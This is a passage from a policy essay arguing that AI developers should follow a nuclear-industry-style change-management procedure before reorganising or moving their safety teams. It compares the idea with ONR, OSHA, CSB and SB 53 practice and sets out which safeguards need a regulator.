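A more serious worry is that the procedure becomes paperwork. The Safety Directors Forum warns that compliance arrangements added as an afterthought encourage a culture "aimed at the appearance rather than spirit of compliance". The Nimrod's safety case was full of documents, and auditors praised the team that managed it. A busy lead could sign for 18 duties in an afternoon without understanding any of them. The conditions for completion therefore require people to do things, such as reproduce a score or explain a threshold to someone who already understands it. A developer could also limit the written assessment to a few pages. Some empty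 paperwork would probably remain, and the reviewer would have to be confident enough to reject a well-written plan that doesn't work.

Managers can also avoid the procedure by calling a reorganisation "streamlining", "realignment" or "new ways of working", though any of these can move a duty from one person to another. Or they can divide a large change into small ones that each look harmless, which ONR calls "salami slicing". The best defence is to base the requirement for an assessment on what changes, whatever the change is called. For example, a developer could require one whenever a safety duty gets a new owner, its owner gets a new manager, or the people doing the work lose a substantial part of their time, budget or access. A register of these changes would let the board's committee notice when small ones add up to a large one.

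Under that definition, the argument over whether OpenAI "disbanded" its Preparedness team would matter much less. The committee would only need to check whether any duty had moved to a new owner and whether that owner was ready. Altman's decision in March 2026 to give up direct oversight of safety would also count, because the safety teams got a new manager. So would many trivial changes, such as a tester covering for a colleague on holiday. The British industry's guide lets operators drop these at the start, and an AI developer could do the same, provided somebody outside the team occasionally checked what had been dropped.

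AI developers should probably be stricter than nuclear operators about replacing the head of a team. Many people at a reactor understand its safety case, so one qualified manager can usually replace another without much risk, but an AI safety team of fifteen may have only one person who remembers why the company accepted a borderline score. A short version of the procedure, covering only the head's own duties, might take a few days.

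Finally, the procedure might protect teams that ought to close. Any team can find reasons why its work is essential, and its members have a strong incentive to list as many duties as they can. The law that protects FEMA has this drawback to a greater degree, because it restricts changes to the agency itself. The procedure here protects duties instead, and the company can end a duty by writing down why. If a team tests for a danger that no longer matters, closing it should be quick, since most of its duties won't need to be handed to anyone else. A time limit also prevents anyone from blocking a change by failing to answer. In Britain, an operator that proposes a category 2 change can go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within the notice period.

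Such rules have limited effect if a chief executive wants to get rid of the team. The executive can appoint a compliant reviewer, and a board that trusts the executive may approve everything. The committee would still have a record of which duties the company chose to stop, so it would be hard for anyone to claim after an accident that they hadn't known.

### What developers can do alone and what needs a regulator

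AI developers already have some of the necessary pieces, mostly for decisions about models rather than about the organisation.

| Safeguard | What developers have done or promised | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for safety decisions | OpenAI has promised to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning | Reasons for reorganisations, tests and individual thresholds |
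| Board oversight | OpenAI's safety committee can review decisions and request reports | A rule that reorganisations of safety teams need its approval |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI let four groups begin work inside the company in November 2026 | Notice before a reorganisation |
| Ways to raise concerns | Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed anonymous reports, and California requires such a channel | A named person for each open concern when a team moves |
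| List of duties with named recipients | No known promise | About 20 person-days of work in the example |
| Parallel working | No known promise | About 75 person-days in the example |
| Outside power to halt a reorganisation | None | A law and a competent regulator |

Most of these gaps would take little effort to fill. A developer could write a list of duties this month, without waiting for a reorganisation, and keep it up to date as nuclear operators do with their baselines. Requiring the board committee's approval would take little more than a sentence in the committee's rules and a few hours of directors' time. Parallel working takes the most staff time, so a developer short of testers might reasonably limit it to the duties that several subjects share and the judgments that depend most on experience.

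A company that does all this voluntarily can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient. BP's policy was voluntary because US regulations did not require it to assess broader reorganisations. Since 1992, the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had required companies to review changes to chemicals, equipment and procedures at dangerous plants. After Texas City, the CSB asked OSHA to require reviews of mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and policies such as budget cuts as well.

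OSHA replied that its standard already covered organisational changes that affected those things, and offered to explain this in a memorandum to its regional offices. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) rated the response unacceptable. A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a regulation, and the CSB feared that employers could overturn OSHA's interpretation by arguing that the rule had never given them fair warning. An AI law that requires "adequate governance" without mentioning reorganisation could lead to a similar dispute.

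Rules also need inspectors to enforce them. Between 1995 and March 2005, OSHA's federal staff carried out no planned inspections of the most comprehensive kind at any oil refinery, although state inspectors carried out six. An AI regulator would need inspectors who could tell whether a handover had really happened or staff had only signed a form, and it would have to compete with the developers it supervised to hire them.

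In California, this problem can be partly solved without a new law, because SB 53 already requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer included this procedure in its framework, the state could probably penalise it for moving a safety team without carrying out the checks. The risk of a penalty would make the developer's promise more credible, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the procedure out of the framework. A legislature could remove that reason by requiring every large developer to have a procedure of this kind.

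Only a government can give an outsider the power to stop a reorganisation, and it should hesitate before giving a regulator detailed control. The IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), by the same advisory group as INSAG-18, warned that regulators who directly run an operator's safety management can weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. Licence Condition 36 largely avoids this because the operator designs its own structure and procedure, while the regulator checks whether they are adequate and steps in when a change looks dangerous. An AI regulator could start with less power. It could require notice of the most serious changes and be able to pause them for a fixed period, such as 20 working days. The fast route would still let a developer respond to an emergency during a pause.
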